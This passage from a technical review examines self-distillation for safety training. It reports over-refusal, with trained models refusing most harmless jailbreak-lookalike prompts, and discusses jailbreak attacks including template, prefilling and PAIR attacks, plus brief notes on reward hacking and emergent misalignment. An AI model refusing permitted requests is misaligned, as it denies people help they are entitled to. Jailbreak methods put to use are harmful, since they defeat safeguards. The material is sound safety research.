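Zhang and colleagues argue that training on such samples helps because code contains two kinds of position. At some, such as the value in a comparison, only one token is right, and any probability on other tokens risks breaking the program. At others, such as the start of a function, several continuations could work. Cutting off unlikely tokens reduces errors at the first kind and leaves several options open at the second. In their toy model, training raises the probability of the right token at a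 one-answer position from 75% to 94.8%. The chance of getting three such positions in a row right rises from 42% to 85%.

Changing the original model's temperature did not match this result, because a single temperature has to work for every position. The best temperature tried scored 43.5%.

They also tried to make the method fail by sampling at a temperature of 2 without excluding unlikely tokens. About 62% of the resulting answers contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish partway through. The model trained on them still reached 48.1%, as long as they excluded unlikely tokens when it answered. Correct solutions seem unlikely to account for much of that improvement.

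Performance fell on other tasks, mainly for smaller models. The 4B Qwen3 instruct model dropped from 47.5% to 31.7% on a shell-scripting test, and from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. An 8B Llama model often answered AIME problems with a block of code instead of a number. The 30B models' scores were mostly stable.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered training in three subjects. The model, a 4B Qwen3, judged its own solutions for relevance, factual errors and overall correctness. It checked each solution five times on each criterion, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject it. The table shows accuracy on two tests per subject. The filtered model was trained on answers selected from eight samples per question.

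| Test | Before training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

Unfiltered training produced more than half of the average gain in science and a little over a quarter in mathematics. It made the model worse at code, but filtering turned that loss into a gain. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, whose 4B instruct model improved by 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 without a filter. One likely reason is that Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a looser cut-off of 95%, so their samples differed less from what the model would have written anyway. This is only a guess,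 because the two experiments also used different versions of the model and different training settings.

A filter can also be too strict for the number of samples. With one solution per mathematics question, requiring every check to pass five times gave an average gain of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points without a filter, probably because too few solutions survived. Keeping only the first accepted solution for each question gave an average gain of 8.4 points, while keeping all of them gave 4.9 points. Replacing the judge's three checks with a simple question about whether the solution was correct also cut the gain to 4.9 points. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) similarly finds that gains in code depend on how many of the accepted samples are correct.

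Safety experiments should include a model trained on unfiltered answers as a control, because without one a developer can't tell how much of an improvement came from the judge. The control could also look safer than it is. Cutting off unlikely tokens tends to favour whatever the model already does most often, so it might make a model that usually refuses a request refuse it more reliably, but also make a jailbreak that usually works succeed more often.

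### Conditions that safety training lacks

With a reliable answer key, a model that sometimes succeeds can improve by several points on new problems without anyone writing solutions for it. Experiments across several model families, in both mathematics and code, support this well. Whether the result carries over to safety depends on conditions that were mostly already met in these experiments.

*Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) attributes the popularity of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in mathematics to the availability of correct answers to filter with. *Re-ReST* (2024), which applies self-training to language agents, lists its need for such feedback as a limitation and warns that self-training can amplify a model's biases. Lee and Liang showed that a model can judge its own answers during training without an answer key, but they still needed one to find out whether the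 training had worked. In safety, the final test usually relies on a classifier or another language model too, so it may miss the same problems as the training judge. ReST is the better comparison for safety training, and its judge's scores kept rising after human ratings had stopped improving.

Safe answers are also easier to reach by accident. Bad reasoning rarely produces the right number on a competition problem, but a model can respond to a request in only a few basic ways, such as refusing or complying. It may refuse because it recognised the danger or because the prompt contained the word "kill", and a judge that checks only whether it refused will accept both. Zelikman and colleagues described this weakness for yes/no questions. In safety training, it could lead to over-refusal.

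The need to start above chance is less of a problem, because most current models have already had some safety training and usually produce at least one answer the judge accepts. The Llama model did so for nearly all of Gupta and colleagues' jailbreaks.

The last difference is that these experiments measured success by average accuracy, usually on test problems much like the training problems. In the MATH experiments of Singh and colleagues, the gains were largest on problems that the model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and smaller on those it solved less often. That result is good for a mathematics benchmark but worse for safety, because attackers can look for the prompts on which the model fails most often and write new ones unlike anything in the training set.

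## Safety experiments with a model's own accepted answers

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct safety test of rejection-sampled self-distillation, training two Llama models on their own safe answers to jailbreaks. Attacks then succeeded far less often, but the models also refused most harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Other experiments have tried to make attacks less successful without causing these refusals.

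### Training on safe answers to jailbreaks

The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests. Three classifiers, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3, voted on each answer. Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,388 were usable for the 8-billion-parameter model because they drew a mix of safe and harmful answers from it. The 3-billion-parameter model had 2,488 usable prompts.

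The 8B model already answered many of the usable prompts safely almost every time. Fewer than 5% of its answers were harmful on 31% of the prompts, and at least 60% were harmful on only 10% of them. Gupta and colleagues therefore ranked the prompts by their share of harmful answers and trained the model on the hardest half, with one safe answer per prompt. For comparison, they trained a second copy on a random half, and a control on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, each with one unfiltered answer from the model. All runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

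The table shows how often WildJailbreak attacks succeeded and how often the models refused harmless prompts. "Lookalikes" are harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, and the ranges show results across two test sets of them. The last two rows are for a later variant that mixes in harmless prompts.

| Training prompts | 8B: attacks | 8B: lookalikes refused | 8B: ordinary refused | 3B: attacks | 3B: lookalikes refused | 3B: ordinary refused |
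|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20.2–22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3–21.8% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 28.4–32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6–28.1% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80.4–83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0–94.1% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 74.3–78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4–92.3% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0–51.2% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2–72.5% | 19.0% |
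| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0–39.8% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4–54.5% | 13.7% |

Training on safe answers cut attack success from 11.5% to 2–3% on the 8B model and from 20.1% to about 1% on the 3B model, but it also caused severe over-refusal. The 8B model went from refusing about a fifth of the lookalikes to refusing 74–84% of them, and both models refused a third or more of ordinary harmless questions. This probably happened because every training prompt was a jailbreak and the judges checked only whether the answer was harmful. A refusal always passes that check, and the training data contained no role-play prompts that the model should have answered.

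Fine-tuning in itself did not cause this, since refusals of lookalikes rose by only 8–10 points in the control on the 8B model, compared with about 60 for the hardest half. But on the 3B model, the control lowered attack success from 20.1% to 11.8% even though the model had trained only on its own answers to harmless questions, so some of the 19-point improvement from safe answers may have nothing to do with safety. The control also made both models less safe on ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, with harmful answers rising from 1.1% to 6.8% on the 8B model and from 8.0% to 10.6% on the 3B. In the ideal calculation, training on unfiltered samples at a temperature of 1 changes nothing, but here it improved safety on one measure and worsened it on another.

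The same three classifiers picked the training answers and decided whether the test attacks had succeeded. If all three mistake the same kind of bad answer for a safe one, training makes that kind of answer more common and the test counts it as safe. A model that refuses four-fifths of harmless prompts that resemble attacks is probably refusing real attacks too, so most of the improvement is likely real, but its measured size depends on how accurate the classifiers are.

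The test also used only one answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, so it can miss harmful answers that the model would sometimes give. The original 8B model failed 11.5% of the test prompts, but when it sampled 64 answers to each of a set of similar prompts for the training set, it gave at least one harmful answer to 48% of them. The 48% figure is closer to the success rate for someone who can retry an attack, and Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the 64-sample measurement after training.

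To reduce over-refusal, they alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless lookalikes, paired with answers in which the model had complied. This lowered refusals of lookalikes to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B, still far above the rates before training, and raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. On WildGuardMix, another set of adversarial prompts, the 8B model kept little or none of its safety gain. The two mixed versions gave harmful answers 2.9% and 4.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% before any training.

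The mixed models refuse less than the unmixed ones but fail more, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in describing them as strictly better trade-offs. A developer has to decide how many extra refusals one prevented attack is worth. The choice of prompts involves the same trade-off. With mixing, using the hardest half of the prompts instead of the random half lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 3 points but raised the rate of refusals of lookalikes by 11–19 points. These results all come from two models in one family.

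### Asking the model to refuse first

Plain filtering can keep only the safe answers that a model gives without being told to. In ThinkSafe, the prompt-steered method described earlier, Lee and colleagues instead told the model to refuse each harmful prompt, then left that instruction out for training. They gave no such instruction for harmless prompts. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, including its reasoning, and they used Llama-Guard-3 to remove the unsafe answers.

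The instruction led the models to produce answers that nearly always passed the filter. Llama-Guard-3 rejected only 0.16% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to harmful prompts and 4.84% of the smallest Qwen3 model's. The highest rate was 12.86%, for the smallest DeepSeek model. Lee and colleagues also tried WildGuard as the judge, got almost identical results, and concluded that the method is robust to the choice of classifier. But when a judge rejects only one answer in 600, switching to another judge can't change much. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how the method would behave if the judge had to reject many more answers.

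Steering also changes which acceptable answers the model learns. Writing $I$ for the instruction and $Z_I$ for the pass rate under it, the ideal target is

$$q_I(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid I, x)\, a(x,y)}{Z_I(x)}$$

and its distance from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_I \,\|\, p) = -\log Z(x) + \mathrm{KL}(q_I \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the divergence caused by plain filtering, and the second is the extra divergence caused by steering. In the earlier example of four possible answers, if the instruction raises the probability of the flat refusal from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowers that of the explained refusal from 0.25 to 0.09, the pass rate rises from 85% to 99%. But among accepted answers, the flat refusal becomes ten times as common as the explained one, up from 2.4 times, and the KL divergence grows from 0.163 to 0.286.

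Lee and colleagues prove that the extra cost for a prompt is at most $\log(1 + V)$, where $V$ measures how unevenly the instruction multiplies the probabilities of the acceptable answers. In the example, the limit is 0.18 and the actual extra cost is 0.12. A high pass rate does not guarantee a small $V$, so a developer can't tell from the pass rate alone how far the instruction has shifted the model's style of refusing. In other work, prompt-steered sampling had worse side effects, including more reward hacking.

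The results were still good, particularly for the larger models. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, XSTest measures refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the reasoning score is an average over four math and science tests.

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.7% → 28.7% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.9% → 64.4% |
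| Qwen3 4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.3% → 53.0% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

Lee and colleagues measure safety as the average of three harmful-answer rates and the XSTest refusal rate, so lower is better. ThinkSafe beat every competing method, including those that copy a larger teacher, on six of the seven models. On the seventh, the 8B DeepSeek model, training on the teacher-written STAR-1 data scored 13.6% and ThinkSafe scored 19.1%. However, the STAR-1 version refused 12% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe, and its reasoning score fell by 3 points.

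The ThinkSafe paper compares its method with online methods only on the 0.6B model. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had a safety average of 37.0% and a reasoning score of 45.7%, while ThinkSafe had 29.7% and 44.0%. On-policy self-distillation had 28.9% and 45.7%. A small change to ThinkSafe closed most of the reasoning gap. On harmless prompts, the new version trained the model to match the original model's full next-token probabilities, not just the tokens it had sampled. This brought the safety average to 26.4% and the reasoning score to 45.5% in about three and a half hours.

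To show that steering was necessary, Lee and colleagues ran a version without the instruction. Its safety average on the 8B Qwen3 model was 21.3%, slightly worse than the untrained model's 19.6%, while ThinkSafe scored 4.5%. But this version used the strict five-out-of-five filter described earlier, which drops most of the prompts that need correcting. Gupta and colleagues required only one safe answer in 64 and saw large improvements. A fair test of steering would compare it with that kind of filter, using the same model and prompts.

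Training on the reasoning also seems to matter. Removing the reasoning from the refusals worsened the 7B DeepSeek model's safety average from 29.5% to 44.4%. The 0.6B Qwen3 model's average improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, though its reasoning score fell by two points.

As with the Llama experiments, one classifier did both jobs. Llama-Guard-3 filtered the training answers and then scored the harmful-answer tests.

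### Correcting each token instead of filtering answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that ThinkSafe still trains on the wrong text. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability a model loses in safety training. The model writes ThinkSafe's answers under an instruction and before training begins, so they may not resemble what it writes when a user sends a harmful prompt. Their alternative, OPSA, applies on-policy self-distillation to safety.

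Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and the extra text it sees is an instruction instead of a reference solution. The current model answers without it. In its basic form, the quantity to minimise for an answer $y$ is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The main experiments averaged this with the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

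Hard filtering discards harmful answers, but OPSA makes most of its corrections on them, because the frozen copy's predictions differ most from those answers. On 500 harmful prompts, the difference peaked within the first ten tokens, at words such as "Sure" and "Here" that begin a compliant answer. SFT on a finished refusal gives the first few tokens no more weight than any others.

A judge still has an indirect role. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and used Llama-Guard-3 to find the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They call this frequency the teacher flip rate. For the 0.6B Qwen3 model, three of the instructions had flip rates of 11%, 71% and 78%, and training with a higher-rate instruction led to fewer harmful answers. The winning instruction forbids the model to "offer a safer or educational version" and requires a brief refusal. For harmless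 prompts, they instead told the frozen copy to help and not to refuse.

In Fu and colleagues' small training runs on the 0.6B model, the model refused 0.3% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts with the weakest of the three instructions and about 24% with the other two. These averages contradict their claim that higher flip rates brought no corresponding rise in over-refusal. They also measured flip rates on HarmBench, one of their test sets, so the HarmBench results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

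For the main comparison, they retrained ThinkSafe themselves, updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. "Harmful" below is the average over three test sets, and "refused" is the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model turned down.

| Model | ThinkSafe: harmful | OPSA: harmful | ThinkSafe: refused | OPSA: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
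| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 8.1% |

OPSA was usually safer, and its reasoning scores were 3 points higher on average. ThinkSafe raised these models' refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak prompts from at most 0.5% to between 8% and 27%, while the same models refused no more than about 5% of XSTest prompts. So the low over-refusal in the original ThinkSafe results partly reflects an easier test, although the heavier training in the rerun may also have increased refusals. Even so, ThinkSafe did much less damage here than unmixed training did to the Llama models, perhaps because its training data included harmless prompts from the start.

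Fu and colleagues intended the comparison to isolate the effect of training on the model's current answers, but OPSA also differs from ThinkSafe in other ways. It compares full probability distributions instead of single sampled tokens, and it uses an instruction, absent from ThinkSafe, that discourages refusing harmless prompts. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in results.

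Under adaptive attacks, a low average success rate can hide how many harmful requests get through. Fu and colleagues tried a large set of human-written jailbreak templates on 159 harmful requests. On the 8B Qwen3 model trained with ThinkSafe, only 1.4% of attempts succeeded, but 90.6% of the requests succeeded with at least one template. With OPSA, the figures were 0.7% and 61.6%. OPSA did best against attacks that write the first words of the model's answer, stopping all of them on the 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 models. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the attack, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

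### Filtering for helpfulness

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, that models refuse sensitive questions they could partly answer. The model rewrites the user's prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revises its own first answer to serve that need safely. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model judges both answers and keeps the revised one only if it is more helpful. SFT then trains the model on the original prompts paired with the kept answers.

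This is still hard filtering, but both the candidates and the test differ from those in the refusal experiments. The candidates are revisions, not raw samples, so the method can produce answers that the model would rarely give to the original prompt. The test compares each revision with the first answer, so a good first answer that the model can't improve produces no training example, and a poor revision passes if the first answer was worse. The filter does not check safety; the researchers measured that afterwards.

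The experiments trained seven models on prompts from two safety benchmarks and compared each model's answers before and after training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did best. After it trained on its own revisions, the judge preferred its new answers in 89.7% of cases and its old ones in 9.1%. With revisions by a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teacher, those figures were 83.4% and 16.3%. Both Qwen3.5 models and Phi-4 also did at least as well with their own revisions as with the teacher's. The two Mistral models did not improve reliably with either. Even before training, the smaller Mistral model's revised answers on one benchmark lost to its first answers 55.2% to 22.9%, mostly because it repeated what it had already said.

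Self-reframing distillation also relies on guidance from outside the model. Manoranjan and colleagues wrote eleven principles with help from a philosophy professor, drawing on John Stuart Mill's view that only preventing harm to others justifies restricting someone. GPT-5.4 then turned these principles into rules for each type of harm. Rewriting the prompt seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. On one benchmark, the full method won 48.5% to 7.3% for the 9B Qwen3.5 model. It still won 49.7% to 11.9% without prompt rewriting, but lost 74.9% to 21.3% without revision of the answer.

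The judge that filtered the training data also scored helpfulness, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 75.5% of a small sample of comparisons. Two other language models not used in the training supported its verdicts. Llama-Guard-3 rated between 91.5% and 100% of the answers safe, depending on the model that produced them.

It is less clear whether SHARD would fix the over-refusal in the Llama experiments. Averaged over all seven models before training, the revised answers beat the first answers 63.4% of the time and lost 21.4% on the most harmful prompts, where the first answer was usually a refusal. On harmless prompts, they won 31.9% and lost 32.0%. The method turns bare refusals into useful partial answers, but a developer whose model refuses harmless role-play prompts would still need to test it on such prompts.

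### How few examples it takes

ThinkSafe, OPSA and SHARD all assume that the model can already behave safely and that training only needs to elicit this behaviour. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before their training, the reasoning model s1.1-7B gave safe answers to an average of 38.3% of harmful prompts across three tests. Fine-tuning it on just ten safety examples from each of three data sets raised the average to 89.3%, 98.2% and 88.4% respectively. With about a thousand examples from the same sets, the average was 98–99%.

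The ten examples came from outside data sets, not from the model's own accepted answers, so the experiment is not self-distillation. But ten examples are far too few to teach a model which requests are dangerous, so s1.1-7B must already have been able to recognize them. That ability probably came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that was given reasoning training to produce s1.1-7B, which scored 82.8% on the same tests. Reasoning training had apparently suppressed the tendency to refuse, and a few examples could restore it.

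The restored refusals were crude and extended to many harmless prompts. The original s1.1-7B model refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts, but after training on ten examples it refused between 48% and 70% of them, depending on the data set. More data helped most when it taught the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. All ten examples from the R1-ACT set involved harmful requests, and the model trained on them answered 43.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The full R1-ACT set includes reasoning about why some requests are harmless, and the model trained on it answered 81.2%. Using a thousand STAR-1 examples instead of ten raised the share answered from 30.2% to 49.2%. With the third data set, DirectRefusal, the model refused about half of the harmless prompts whether it was trained on ten examples or a thousand.

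A low attack success rate is therefore a weak way to judge a self-training method. If ten examples can make a model refuse nearly all harmful requests, a thousand carefully filtered ones should too. It is harder to train a model to refuse only harmful requests, and by that standard the unmixed Llama models did badly, while ThinkSafe and OPSA did better but still not well.

A model can also produce safe answers to a prompt that it has answered unsafely. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied models that had learned safety reasoning from larger teacher models. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers had internal representations closer to those of the model before safety training, so some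 of the old behaviour may have survived. Picking the answer least like the old model cut attack success by between 28% and 35% on average across three benchmarks, with some loss of general ability. Although these models learned from teachers, the result suggests that filtering a model's own answers would often leave a safe one to train on.

Whether self-training helps may depend on how much safe behaviour the model still has. A student course project at Stanford tested this on models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The harmful data here was bad medical advice. The students ran ten rounds of self-distillation without a judge, and only cut off unlikely tokens during sampling. In a mildly misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, misaligned answers fell from 10.2% to 5.8%. In a more severely misaligned version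 they rose from 15.2% to 19.0%, which fits the idea that the method strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. The experiment was small, with one run per condition, eight test questions and a single language model as the scorer. With 400 answers per test, the rise in the severe case could easily be chance.

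## Whether it can produce behaviour the model does not already show

In most of the safety experiments above, training made the model do more often what it could already do. Critics of self-training argue that it can never do more than this, and that it only amplifies existing behaviour. Whether they are right depends on the sense in which a behaviour is missing. There are four possibilities:

- The behaviour has zero probability.
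- It has some probability, but too little to appear among the samples.
- It never appears on this prompt, but it does appear on others.
- The model has all the parts of the behaviour but has not combined them.

Rejection-sampled self-distillation cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model has no chance of producing. It can reinforce a rare behaviour if the developer draws enough samples, and it can carry a behaviour from one prompt to another if the prompts are similar enough. It can strengthen a new combination of parts only after the model has produced that combination at least once.

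### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

When a behaviour has exactly zero probability, the cause is usually a cut-off used in sampling, which a developer can loosen. But a behaviour that is possible may still be useless for training if it takes too many samples to appear. Even random tokens would produce a good answer given enough attempts.

If a prompt has pass rate $Z$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent samples is accepted is $1 - (1 - Z)^N$. The last column below applies this formula to 5,000 prompts that all have the same pass rate.

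| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 64 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Prompts out of 5,000 with a success in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 59 | 4,812 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 | 2,372 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | 310 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 | 32 |

If only 0.1% of a model's answers pass the filter, someone who samples 64 answers to a single prompt will usually conclude that the model can't produce the behaviour. Yet sampling 64 answers to each of 5,000 such prompts would yield about 310 training examples. Ten outside examples were enough to bring back refusals in Xie and colleagues' reasoning model, so 310 could be plenty if what the model learns on those prompts carries over to the rest. Sampling three thousand short refusals takes little compute, but sampling three thousand attempts at a task that takes an agent several hours takes a lot.

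### The sharpening theorem

Huang and colleagues proved a lower limit on this cost. They studied self-improvement without any outside judge, where the model's own probabilities decide which answer is best. Write $y^*(x)$ for the complete answer that the original model considers most probable. This answer can still be rare, because probability is spread over an enormous number of possible strings. Their coverage coefficient is

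$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts. Since $1/p$ is the average number of samples it takes to draw an answer once, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the average wait for the best answer, and a large value means poor coverage. Hard prompts dominate it. If the best answer has a probability of 10% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, its average probability is about 5%, which suggests a wait of 20 samples. The coefficient is 505.

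The aim is a new model that gives $y^*(x)$ more than half the probability on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The theorem states that for any $C$ there is a class of models $\Pi$, all with coverage coefficients of at most about $C$, on which every algorithm that reliably reaches this aim needs a total number of samples of at least

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2 \, (1 + \log(C/\epsilon))}$$

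up to a constant factor. Here $\log|\Pi|$ measures how many different models the algorithm has to allow for. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, ten times worse coverage means ten times as many samples. Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-$N$ filtering followed by SFT needs only slightly more than this minimum, provided the network can represent the best-of-$N$ distribution. In the worst case, then, the method is close to the best that anyone can do with the same access to the model.

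The theorem covers only algorithms limited to drawing answers from the original model and reading off their probabilities, a narrower scope than its use in arguments about self-training sometimes suggests. An algorithm that samples from the updated model and deliberately explores unusual answers can escape the limit when the class of models has a helpful structure. Even without exploration, choosing the number of samples separately for each prompt reduces the dependence on $\epsilon$ from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$. The limit is also a worst case over a class of models built for the proof, in which learning about one prompt need not help with the next.

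For safety, the theorem's largest gap is that "best" means "most probable under the original model". On a jailbreak that usually works, the most probable answer may well be harmful, and sharpening towards it would make the model worse. A judge with its own standard changes the target. The waiting time still applies, with $1/Z$ in place of $1/p(y^*)$, but the theorem shows how much sampling a behaviour requires, not that the behaviour is out of reach. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a later theoretical paper, proves a harsher limit for rewards that depend only on the outcome, where any training algorithm may in the worst case need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the original model.

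### Coverage before and after training

The best-known experiments on this question used reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the AIME contest, and tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also tested two models on code and one on problems with images.

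In all three areas, the trained model was clearly better with one attempt, but the original model caught up as attempts increased and had usually overtaken it by tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32B model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The next table follows one run on the 7B model, using competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
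|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the problems the model trained on. Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained about 3 points of single-attempt accuracy on new problems and lost more than 4 points of coverage.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it ever got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The trained model also solved mostly the same problems as the original. On the 2024 AIME, the original 7B model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including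 one that the original had not solved.

The evidence that reinforcement learning fails to widen coverage is stronger than the evidence that it reduces coverage. Yue and colleagues also trained the 7B model with six different algorithms. On new Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 was between 67.0% and 69.7% after training, compared with 69.1% before, and three of the six trained models scored slightly higher than the original. Some other studies find that coverage grows when the test also checks the reasoning. Training on another model's answers had a much clearer effect. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than it had before that training, at every number of attempts.

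#### From reinforcement learning to filtered fine-tuning

None of these experiments used rejection-sampled self-distillation. The result plausibly carries over, because both methods learn only from the model's own samples, and an SFT step on accepted answers is an estimate of the basic policy gradient. Both also need at least one sampled answer to succeed. In GRPO, an answer's update depends on how far its reward is above or below its group's average, so if all the answers fail, their rewards are equal and contribute no update. In filtered fine-tuning, there are then no accepted answers to train on.

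The inference from reinforcement learning to SFT is still indirect. Reinforcement learning also makes failed answers less likely, and its repeated sampling of new answers favours the most common accepted one, so SFT on a fixed data set may lose less coverage. Singh and colleagues' filtered fine-tuning raised pass@K, though they did not test very large values of K.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested the filtered method directly. The task was to infer a short text-processing program from two examples of its input and output, and an exact interpreter checked the answers. Strozzi started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already write such programs, sampled programs from it, kept those that also worked on further examples, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process once.

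| | Easier tasks: pass@8 | Easier tasks: pass@64 | Harder tasks: pass@8 | Harder tasks: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The curves cross here too, and the starting model was ahead at 64 attempts in all four independent training runs. The average gain in pass@8 also shrank from the first round to the second, from 7.2 points to 1.9 on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. Strozzi calls this amplification rather than an extension of the model's reach. The loss of coverage was not visible in the training set, where the number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

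The experiment used only one small model, one toy programming language and two rounds. Total coverage could also fall even if the model solved a few new tasks. But of the available experiments, this one is closest to the method in question, and its result is consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

Newer models show a similar pattern on longer tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pretrained models with their released, fully trained versions on three benchmarks that involve using tools over several turns. In 36 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs, extra attempts (up to 128) helped the released version less than the pretrained one. On a simulated online shop, the pretrained version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 completed more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the released version completed 56%. However, the released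 version succeeded on every attempt for 26.0% of tasks, compared with none for the pretrained version.

The companies' training recipes are mostly secret, so the cause could be fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The pretrained models also received a helpful prompt and more lenient parsing of their tool calls, which were withheld from the released versions because they made those versions perform worse. The 44% is still a warning for developers who want to add safe behaviour through self-training. The finished model may have stopped producing something that an earlier checkpoint sometimes did, in which case it could be worth sampling from the earlier one.

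Training a model on its own answers does not always reduce coverage. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a self-supervised fine-tuning method designed to raise coverage. The method raised it on new coding problems whether or not the researchers filtered out incorrect programs.

### Reaching new prompts in small steps

A model that never shows a behaviour on one prompt may still learn it from training on its answers to other prompts. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network of 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The network then answered sums one digit longer than any it had seen, and they added 50,000 of its answers to the training data and trained it further. After they repeated this with longer and longer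 sums, the network could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

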